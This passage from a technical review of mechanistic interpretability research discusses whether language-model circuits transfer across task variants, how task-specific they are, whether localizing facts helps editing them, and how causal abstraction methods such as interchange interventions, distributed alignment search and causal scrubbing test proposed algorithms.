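The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the prompt the stream came from at least 94% of the time. But copying worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, so this doesn't show that the earlier steps were the same.

The model's prediction does seem to settle later for rare words than for common ones. When Bayat Makou and colleagues read off the prediction after each layer, it settled 78–90% of the way through the network for rare words and 61–72% for common words. A transfer score can't reveal this difference because it depends only on the final output.

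### Edge-level and source-level scoring

Suppose head A feeds heads B and C, and a circuit contains only the edge from A to B. Edge-level evaluation keeps that edge and gives every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value. Source-level evaluation keeps everything A sends, including to C, because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues write that most circuit studies evaluate whole components in this way.

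They scored the universal core both ways. In Pythia-1.4B, its accuracy was about 12% at the edge level and 85 percentage points higher at the source level. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points. Someone who used only source-level scores would conclude that the larger model's universal core was nearly complete, even though most of that accuracy came from edges outside the core.

The 85 points apply to a core that the researchers knew was incomplete. Pythia-1.4B's full circuits score about 88% at the edge level, so source-level scoring could add at most 12 points. The problem is worst for claims that a very small set of edges is enough.

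### One circuit, many mechanisms

Rai and colleagues deliberately produced the opposite mismatch by searching for one circuit on a mixture of two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads, for example, that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and then has to name what box D contains. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges each time.

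| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits from the separate tasks fail on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does at least as well as each of them on its own task, because the search mostly combined the two. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% also appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A model of this size has around a million edges, so the top 5% leaves plenty of room for both circuits.

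Addition and entity binding are clearly different tasks, but the same thing could happen unnoticed within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored below the target variant's own circuit by more than the variation from resampling the test prompts. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs.

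| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In one of its clearest cases, a circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But circuits for sequence completion transferred in every case, so changing the surface form of a task doesn't always change the circuit it needs.

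Overlap would have been a poor substitute for the transfer test. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. It was lower, at 0.45, only for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence of different mechanisms. One-way transfer, the most common result, is harder to interpret. According to Rai and colleagues, it means that either one mechanism includes the other or the two partly overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also works for adding two, but a circuit for adding two doesn't work for adding three.

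One-way failure can also occur without any clear difference in mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare words. Yet the transfer efficiency was 97%, so the edges that the circuits didn't share helped on all the bands. The circuits for common words were smaller and may simply have been less complete. Rai and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing circuits of equal size, but a variant could still need more edges to run the same computation. Adding the missing edges to a shared core and checking which prompts improve would help tell these possibilities apart.

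### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits, an approach they call Data-driven Circuit Discovery. Ordinary methods score every edge on each prompt and then average across the dataset, which is where separate mechanisms get mixed. Their version of the sorting step works as follows:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
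2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each pattern of marked edges to 20 numbers, and group prompts whose patterns are similar.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The method separates different tasks well. In GPT-2 Small, it sorted a mixture of indirect-object and sequence-completion prompts into seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task.

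Within a task, the results are mixed. For the seven pairs of variants with no transfer, the method put between 87% and 100% of prompts in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for a random split. But only four of the seven pairs produced circuits that clearly covered different variants, and random splits produced such circuits for two pairs. Where transfer worked in one or both directions, the method was not consistently better than a random split. Rai and colleagues also had to fix the number of groups in these tests, because the automatic rule made too many.

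They therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ. They are right to be cautious, because the method groups prompts by which edges score highly, and the study of word frequency shows that differences in which edges score highly can be irrelevant to the computation. Each group's circuit still needs a transfer test.

Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found almost no overlap between their template groups, and people can phrase a task in endless ways, so they conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. They also doubt that training models with very few nonzero weights would help, because this increased the overlap between circuits for different tasks as well as between circuits for different templates.

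Low overlap alone doesn't justify that conclusion. But Wu and colleagues report a case in which they tried to use a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead. They suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would define tasks by the model's behaviour, but it would also make the claim that each task has one circuit true by definition.

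### Circuits for single prompts

Even a well-chosen group of prompts requires some averaging. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) instead traces a separate circuit for each prompt with a method called ACC++, which needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

ACC++ looks for whatever makes a head attend from one position, d, to another, s. Before normalisation, the score that determines this attention is

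score(d, s) = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s),

where x_d and x_s are the residual stream at the two positions. The vectors uₖ and vₖ are pairs of matching directions computed from the head's weights, and σₖ is the strength of each pair. Because x_d is a sum of earlier outputs, every earlier component contributes a certain amount along each direction. ACC++ removes the most influential contributions until the attention to s falls below a threshold. It does the same for x_s, records what it removed as edges, and repeats the process for the earlier heads. An edge in the finished circuit therefore shows both which component sent something and the direction along which it sent it.

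Franco and colleagues traced circuits for indirect-object prompts with two name orders and fifteen wordings. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order, and wording made no visible difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording. So which prompt variants count as different depends on the model as well as the task.

The same head can also receive different signals. One of GPT-2 Small's name mover heads is in the circuits for both name orders. When a prompt begins with "Jack and Kelly" and the answer is "Kelly", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". The name mover relies on more general signals about repeated structure when the prompt begins with "Justin and Daniel" and the answer is "Justin". The combined signals it receives at the end of the sentence point in partly opposite directions.

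Franco and colleagues interpret this as two mechanisms that share a head. A simpler explanation is that the opposing signals are two values of one quantity, such as whether the answer came first or second. The algorithm would then be the same for both orders. This explanation would fit the 2022 finding that the earlier heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name. The verbal descriptions can't show which explanation is right, since even in GPT-2 Small only 63% of signals had a description that passed a statistical check.

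Prompts in different languages show a similar pattern. In the multilingual model mGPT, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. The languages shared many components, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language, which a list of heads would not show.

### Changing the prompts and the answers

A task can also vary in the answers it allows. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) tested whether circuits for animacy, the distinction between living agents and inanimate things, hold across such changes. "The victim was examined by the" should be followed by a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" should be followed by an inanimate cause. They scored each model by its average logit for more than 400 nouns for people minus its average logit for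 more than 400 inanimate nouns.

Researchers used EAP-IG to find circuits in four models. Reaching 85% faithfulness took 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Ablating only the top 20 edges reduced faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, so the circuits contained edges that the task depends on.

Punzo and colleagues then tested the frozen circuits on new prompts from an existing grammar benchmark, on prompts whose answers were named entities instead of common nouns, and on prompts with both changes. Each cell gives the full model's accuracy, then the circuit's.

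| Model | New prompts | New answers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 85%, 95% | 100%, 69% | 86%, 5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 92%, 70% | 100%, 83% | 84%, 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89%, 91% | 100%, 89% | 94%, 17% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 84%, 33% | 100%, 79% | 94%, 52% |

The circuits performed fairly well when only the prompts or only the answers changed, except that Qwen's much smaller circuit failed on the new prompts. All four circuits performed badly when both changed, although the full models still did well. Testing each change only separately would have made the circuits look more general than they are.

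The circuits may have kept some of the distinction despite the collapse. At 5% accuracy, GPT-2 Small's circuit chose the wrong kind of name almost every time, which could come from a constant bias towards one set of names. Accuracy is a better guide here than the faithfulness scores, because all four scores are identical in the first and last tests even though the answers being scored were different.

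A new search on the original prompts with named entities as answers produced circuits with 92–96% accuracy. These circuits overlapped with the original ones by about 0.4 to 0.7. Punzo and colleagues conclude that they found a circuit for one form of animacy judgement rather than a general one. Their evidence covers only prompts that the models already answered correctly, just under half of the original pairs.

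### Predicting where a model will fail

Differences between circuits may be useful even when nobody knows what the circuits compute. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, uses them to predict which versions of a task a model will get wrong. Instead of deciding which edges belong to a circuit, Sun gives every edge e a score:

c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(model)],

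where L is a measure of performance. The stability of two subtasks is the rank correlation between their lists of scores. It is 1 if the edges come in the same order of importance for both. A model is stable on a task if this correlation is high on average across its subtasks.

Sun tested Gemma 2 2B on addition, divided into 64 subtasks by how many digits each number had, from one to eight. The circuits for these subtasks formed about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from problems with a longer second number, although swapping the numbers doesn't change the sum. Swapping the digit counts also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

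A model should sometimes use different circuits for different inputs of the same task. In logical expressions that contain only "not", brackets never change the answer, but the small model phi-1.5 used different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added brackets. In expressions with both "not" and "and", brackets can change the answer, so a good model should process expressions with and without them differently. phi-1.5 again used different circuits, but its accuracy held up. A researcher therefore has to know which changes to the input should matter before treating a change of circuit as a warning.

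Sun acknowledges that the measure ignores whether two circuits implement the same algorithm, but argues that duplicate circuits are undesirable even if they do, because a model with fewer of them is simpler. Phantom specialisation, however, shows how the correlation could be low without any loss of accuracy. The measure is more convincing when behaviour also changes, as it does here.

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), de Varda, Pandey and colleagues extend this idea to individual problems. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the same addition and subtraction problems, written in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with numerals, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

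They paired each problem, such as "44 + 22 =", with a version that has the sign reversed, "44 − 22 =". They then used attribution patching to score how much each MLP neuron contributed to the model's preference for its own answer to the first problem over its own answer to the second. This method doesn't need an answer key, because it works even when both answers are wrong. The numeric circuit is the top-scoring 1% of neurons on problems written in numerals. A verbal problem's loading is the sum of those neurons' scores on that problem.

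Loading predicted which verbal problems a model would get right. It correlated positively and significantly with correctness in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29. The researchers also patched the neurons directly, to check that the result didn't depend on the approximation in attribution patching. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the model was again more likely to solve problems on which the patch had more effect.

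Loading predicts failure better than it predicts success. When loading was low, accuracy was close to zero. When it was high, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed. Using the numeric circuit thus seems close to necessary for solving a verbal problem, but not sufficient. A user could treat low loading as a fairly reliable warning that the model will get the problem wrong.

Simpler signals can predict correctness as well as loading does, or better. In Llama 3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues compared loading with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. In English, loading accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness and entropy for 11.9%. The figures were 5.3% and 20.4% in Spanish, and 6.0% and 11.1% in Italian. But loading contributed information that entropy lacked, and it matched or beat two probes trained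 on 2,000 numeric problems to predict correctness.

None of this required explaining how the neurons add or subtract, and the researchers say they haven't linked the neurons to an algorithm. They can use the numeric circuit to identify problems the model will probably get wrong. But without that link, when the model uses the circuit and still fails, they can't tell from the circuit which step went wrong.

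## Checking whether a circuit is specific to its task

Suppose the device that multiplies by six shares a battery with a second device that sorts words. Removing the battery stops both devices on every input, so both need it, but they have no algorithm in common.

A language model can have components that it needs for almost every task. A circuit is specific to its task if ablating it harms that task more than it harms others. Without testing for specificity, a researcher who finds that two tasks share components can't tell whether the model solves them in a similar way or needs those components for almost everything.

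### Earlier findings of shared circuits

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared indirect object identification with a task called Coloured Objects, whose prompts list three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of one. In GPT-2 Medium, 32 attention heads were important for at least one task, and 25 of these (78%) were important for both.

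In the Coloured Objects task, as in the indirect-object task, early heads detect a repeated word and mover heads copy the answer. But in Coloured Objects, a different group of heads steers the mover heads towards the object in the question. These heads replace the inhibition heads, which steer the mover heads away from the wrong name in the indirect-object task.

GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three listed colours. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all three colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

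The intervention required knowing the wrong answers in advance. The negative mover head directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so forcing it alone raised accuracy to 78.1% without relying on the rest of the circuit. The inhibition heads are better evidence of a shared mechanism. Forcing only them raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the account of the indirect-object circuit predicts.

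Some pairs of tasks overlapped less. Only 3 of the 18 components in GPT-2 Medium's Greater-Than circuit were also in its indirect-object circuit. In the larger GPT-2 XL, none of the ten most important heads for indirect objects were among the ten most important for Coloured Objects. But five of the indirect-object heads played the same role on both tasks, so comparing only the top heads can miss a similarity.

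In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. They kept one circuit at a time, ablated everything else, and measured how much of the model's logit difference remained on each task.

| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
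| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Indirect objects | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The last row serves as a control. The indirect-object circuit included every MLP block and still failed on the sequence tasks, so those tasks also depend on particular attention heads.

Lan and colleagues used a weaker control, random heads, in Llama-2-7B. Ablating the 80 to 90 heads of a sequence circuit caused errors on between 92% and 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, while ablating 100 random heads caused errors on 33% of the additions and 20% of the subtractions. They concluded that sequences and arithmetic share circuits. But they didn't ablate the circuit of an unrelated task, so the model may need these heads for most tasks.

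In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer on ten ways of editing a string, such as copying it, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. The circuit for copying scored 0.64 out of 1 for faithfulness on the swapping task. A swap leaves most symbols in place, so copying gets those symbols right. On the symbols where the two tasks have different answers, the circuit scored 0.01.

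They also merged circuits. Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could perform "echo", which repeats only the last symbol, but the merged circuit did so with 78% accuracy. This suggests that the model has reusable parts, though it doesn't establish how they combine. Merging could also weaken a skill that one of the circuits already had.

### Measuring consistency and specificity

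Li and Subramani (2026) directly tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours in a passage, and easy and hard science exam questions. Their five main models were two versions of Gemma 2 2B, two of Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. They scored parts with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, and ran everything once with whole components as units and once with single MLP neurons.

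For each of 1,000 prompts i in a task, they took the top-scoring 10% of units as that prompt's circuit, Cᵢ. The task circuit S consists of the units that appear in at least half of these. They measured consistency as

reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.

If every prompt's circuit has 20 units and 15 of them are in S, reuse is 75%.

Removing any large set of units harms a model, so they compared each circuit with a capacity-matched control, which is a random set from outside the circuit with the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. With acc for accuracy on 200 held-out prompts,

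necessity = (acc with control ablated − acc with S ablated) / acc of the intact model.

A random control can't show whether the units matter for this task in particular. For that they used the circuits of the other tasks. Let Δ(A, S) be the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating circuit S. Then

specificity gap of A = Δ(A, circuit of A) − average over other tasks B of Δ(A, circuit of B).

For example, if ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is 5 points. Every term is a drop in accuracy on the same task, so the gap doesn't depend on whether some tasks are easier to disrupt than others.

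| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits recur from prompt to prompt, but ablating a task's own circuit does little more damage than ablating another task's. Neuron circuits recur less, but ablating a task's own circuit does much more damage than ablating another task's. These results come from zero ablation. Mean ablation gave similar results, with the difference in damage under EAP-IG being 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

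Some tasks were exceptions. Boolean logic circuits had low necessity with both kinds of unit, and ablating the neuron circuit for indirect objects did not change accuracy on that task.

### How much the choice of units explains

Component circuits overlap partly because there are so few components. Gemma 2 2B has 234, so the top 10% is about 24. Under EAP-IG, at least 83% of each task circuit in this model consists of MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 of these blocks, so the circuits for different tasks have to be similar. Removing nearly all the MLP blocks probably also ruins most tasks, whichever circuit the blocks came from, so any specificity gap would be small.

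This can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama and Qwen circuits contain many more attention heads and their average gaps under EAP-IG were still between −0.6 and 2.7 points. But it does affect the necessity scores. For addition in Llama 3.2 3B, the circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, so a control from outside the circuit can't contain any. Part of the measured difference may exist because MLP blocks matter more than heads.

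A task can have a small, stable set of neurons even when most of the high-scoring neurons change from prompt to prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, each prompt's circuit under EAP-IG contains about 24,000 neurons, while the average task circuit contains 2,242, or about 1% of the model's neurons. Most of the 24,000 don't recur in half the prompts. Li and Subramani ablated the few neurons that do recur, and this produced the large specificity gap.

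The scoring method can affect which components a circuit includes more than the task does. With components as units, the EAP-IG and relevance-patching circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which would produce this pattern even if the tasks had little else in common. With neurons as units, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped more (0.16) than circuits for different tasks did (no more than 0.12 on average in any model). A percentage of shared components is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between unrelated tasks under the same method.

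### What the shared components do

If two tasks share a general-purpose core, the components they don't share might be specific to each task. Li and Subramani tested this by splitting each pair of component circuits into a shared part and the parts exclusive to each task. For every task except addition, ablating the shared part did the most damage. Ablating an exclusive part generally harmed other tasks about as much as its own. But ablating the part exclusive to addition removed 95% of accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks, so component circuits can sometimes contain components specific to their task.

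In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which Li and Subramani didn't analyse further. They recorded where the other three, all attention heads, attended at the end of 16 prompts from each task.

One head puts 76% of its attention on the marker that begins every text. This pattern, called an attention sink, often means that the prompt contains little the head responds to. Another head puts 74% of its attention on the prompt itself, much of it on the digits in addition prompts, the truth values in Boolean logic prompts and the names in indirect-object prompts. The third divides its attention between the opening marker and the prompt, where it attends most to the answer labels of multiple-choice questions.

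The second head could be useful for almost any task, because it fetches whatever the question is about. Attention weights alone can't confirm this, since they don't show what the head writes to the residual stream.

Li and Subramani tested whether learned features combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, they used sparse autoencoders, which re-express the residual stream as a large set of features that are mostly inactive at any one time. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits and about as specific. The average gap was 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Features were much less consistent than components, with average reuse of 17.3%, compared with at least 91% for components on every task. Average reuse for neurons was 9.4%, and most of the difference between features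 and neurons came from addition.

In the indirect-object task, 256 features recurred in at least half the prompts, but removing them left accuracy at 100%. When the researchers removed each prompt's own top-scoring features, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. A circuit that includes only the recurring parts can therefore leave out the step a researcher wants to explain.

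All of these models have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the tasks requires a long or multi-step answer. Larger models might have the capacity for circuits that are both stable and distinct.

### Shared machinery and shared operations

Li and Subramani also consider a more favourable reading of the overlap. Training may encourage a model to build general operations, such as finding a relevant item in the prompt, and apply them to many tasks. The shared core would then be worth studying in its own right. It may show more about how a model generalises than whatever is unique to addition does.

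This is plausible, and the changes in the mover heads' attention in the Coloured Objects experiment support it. But two tasks can share one operation without sharing an algorithm. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected attention heads on symbolic prompts and found that intervening on them also had an effect on prompts in ordinary language. Both sets of prompts asked for a yes or a no, so the heads might combine evidence in both cases or might only help to produce the answer. Comparing tasks with different answer formats would help to distinguish these possibilities.

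Low overlap is just as ambiguous. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) examined tasks that involve moving around a cycle, such as naming the day two days after Monday or the month two months before May. Their main analysis covered the seven tasks on which Qwen2.5 7B did well enough, and in each one the model's activations placed the items roughly in a circle. They found a separate circuit of MLP neurons for each task. The circuits were all in the same layer, but their median overlap was only 0.122.

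They then tested whether activations from one task could be used in another:

1. Run the model on a question about days, and set the neurons in the months circuit to zero.
2. Fill those neurons with their activations from a question about months, at about the same point in the cycle and with the same shift, such as two steps forward.
3. Repeat step 2 with a months question that has a different shift, such as two steps back.

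They scored the result with the same kind of ratio as in ordinary activation patching, where 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the answer. The ratio uses the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones.

Across 42 ordered pairs of tasks, activations with the right shift scored 0.651 higher than those with the wrong shift (95% confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838). The neurons in one task's circuit therefore seem to carry the size and direction of the shift in a form that affects other tasks, even though the circuits share few neurons.

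The evidence for repair is weaker. Desai and Pendharkar used two further controls, one with activations from the opposite side of the cycle and one with random neurons. The right activations beat the average of all three controls by 0.252. Combined with the 0.651, this implies an average advantage of only about 0.05 over the two further controls. Most of the 0.651 may therefore come from the harm done by a wrong shift.

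The low overlap also calls for some caution. The search looked for the smallest sufficient set of neurons, so it may have chosen different members of a larger group of interchangeable neurons for different tasks. Only three of the seven circuits stayed above the researchers' threshold for sufficiency on new prompts. Desai and Pendharkar still have good reason to separate the question of which neurons two tasks share from whether one task can use what the other computes. Answering the second question requires intervening on what the neurons carry.

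### Locating a fact and editing it

People often want to locate a behaviour so that they can change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the way to correct a fact is to edit the place where the model stores it, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject, such as "The Space Needle", restored the clean outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. They then edited the model with ROME, which rewrites one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer, and checked whether edits worked better in layers where restoring the clean outputs had recovered more of the probability.

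Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The layer edited accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship with other editing methods, models and datasets. They also designed a version of the editing problem that closely resembled tracing, in which the editor had to make the model give the true answer despite the noise. In that version, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

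Causal tracing and editing test different things. Suppose someone wants the multiplying device to return 60 for an input of 5, twice its normal output. They can insert a doubling box before the first box, between the two boxes or after the second. All three edits work, so their success doesn't show where the device already doubles its input. A transformer also has many places to intervene, because every component adds to the same residual stream.

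Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, later found the same problem with reasoning in the other direction, from a successful edit to a location. An earlier study had linked truthfulness to 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model. Using that study's editing method, Wang and Veitch confirmed that changing these heads made answers more truthful and that changing 16 random heads usually had little effect. By ordinary standards, this is good evidence that the 16 heads are special.

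They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The edits to random heads often worked as well as the edits to the chosen ones, and about as well as training the whole model to be truthful. They also edited 24 heads one at a time, and five of these single-head edits worked just as well. A probe could not accurately read truthfulness from any of those five heads.

An optimised edit can introduce a new signal, so it may show only where someone can control the model. An edit is better evidence about the existing computation when researchers can predict its effects on later components as well as on the answer. Merullo and colleagues, for example, predicted how the mover heads would respond.

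Editing in the right place may still have side effects. Li and Subramani point out that if many tasks depend on the same MLP blocks, changing one of those blocks may affect all of those tasks. They add that this applies less to methods that adjust a single direction in the activations. Their experiments removed whole components, which is much cruder than changing one fact, so we can't use the specificity gap to predict how much damage a particular edit will do.

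Researchers therefore have to measure the side effects after the edit. Hase and colleagues checked whether an edit about Paris also changes the model's answers about Marseille. A similar check on unrelated tasks, such as addition, would test for the wider damage that editing shared components can cause.

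## Testing a proposed algorithm against the network

Suppose a researcher has found a circuit for adding three numbers and believes that the network adds the first two, then adds the third. A faithfulness score can't test this belief, because every correct way of adding gives the same answers. The researcher needs an experiment in which the proposed algorithm predicts a different output from the alternatives.

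The algorithm computes S = a + b, then outputs S + c. On a base input of a = 2, b = 3, c = 4, it outputs 9. On a second input, the source, with a = 6, b = 1, c = 5, S is 7 and the output is 12. If we run the algorithm on the base input again but set S to 7, it outputs 7 + 4 = 11, which differs from the correct output for either input.

The researcher then does the same thing to the network. They run it on the source, save the activation they think represents a + b, and copy it into the run on the base. This is an interchange intervention, which is ordinary activation patching except that a proposed algorithm determines the expected output in advance. With these numbers, every combination of inputs that the activation might carry leads to a different output.

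| What the copied activation carries | Output on the base |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 9 |
| a | 13 |
| b | 7 |
| c | 10 |
| a + b | 11 |
| b + c | 8 |
| a + c | 14 |
| The whole sum | 12 |

An output of 8 would support a rival algorithm, a + (b + c). Copying a value from one run into another can show which of its three inputs the network has already combined. The same method could not reveal the order of the boxes in the multiplying device, because that device has only one input.

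An activation that carries a and b separately, not yet added, would also produce an output of 11. To check for this, the researcher can look for a part of the activation that carries a alone. If there is one, copying only that part gives 13.

### Causal abstraction

The general theory behind this test is causal abstraction. It starts with an alignment, which assigns each variable in the algorithm a location in the network, along with a function τ that translates the activations there into a value of the variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment if, for every input x and every intervention that sets activations N to n,

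τ(network on x, with N set to n) = algorithm on τ(x), with the matching variable set to τ(n).

In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and intervening on the algorithm.

Real networks rarely meet this standard exactly, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a graded score called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). IIA is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's.

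A score needs a baseline because a useless alignment can score about 0.5 when the answer is only true or false. The test is also easier when the base and the source have the same value of a + b, because the swap should change nothing.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use the same framework to describe activation patching, path patching, circuit analysis and several other methods.

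### Distributed alignment search

A variable may not have neurons of its own. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that receives p and q, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when p and q are both 1.

Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ stands for p. The base is p = 0, q = 1 and the source is p = 1, q = 1, so copying p from the source to the base should change the answer to "true". Copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false". But the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates it back, copies the first coordinate and rotates it forward again, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the answer is "true". The network does represent p separately, but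 along a direction that involves both units.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically:

1. Write down the algorithm and choose a variable to look for.
2. Choose a layer of the network and a number of dimensions, k, for the variable.
3. Collect pairs of base and source inputs, and calculate what the algorithm outputs for each pair after the swap.
4. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the two activation vectors. Copy the first k coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the rest of the network run.
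5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in step 5.

The swap leaves the coordinates outside the first k at their base values. Choosing k takes trial and error, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version of the method that learns k along with the rotation.

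Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and decides whether (w = x) has the same truth value as (y = z). One algorithm computes the two equalities and then compares them. DAS found an alignment for it in the first layer with an IIA of 1.00, while the best alignment from a search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60. A rival algorithm that only stores the first object stayed at chance, about 0.5. They report IIA on the training pairs, so these figures may be somewhat high.

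They also tested for the ambiguity in the addition example by looking for the identity of w inside the part of the layer that stood for w = x. They found nothing above chance, so the network seems to store the result of the comparison. A second experiment, on the language model BERT, had a different result. BERT had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another. DAS found what looked like a variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", and IIA was again 1.00. But the variable split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word, so the model had only stored the words side by side.

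### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests an algorithm by making swaps that should not matter:

1. State which part of the network computes each variable, and which parts are irrelevant.
2. Take an input, and replace each relevant activation with one from another input on which the variable has the same value.
3. Replace the irrelevant activations with ones from inputs chosen at random.
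4. Work backwards from the output, applying the same rule to whatever feeds each part, with fresh inputs each time.
5. Measure how much of the network's performance survives.

In the addition example, the base is again 2, 3, 4, and a suitable source is 1, 4, 9, since a + b is 5 in both. If the activation carries a + b, the output stays at 9. If it carries only a, the output falls to 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, and the hypothesis fails.

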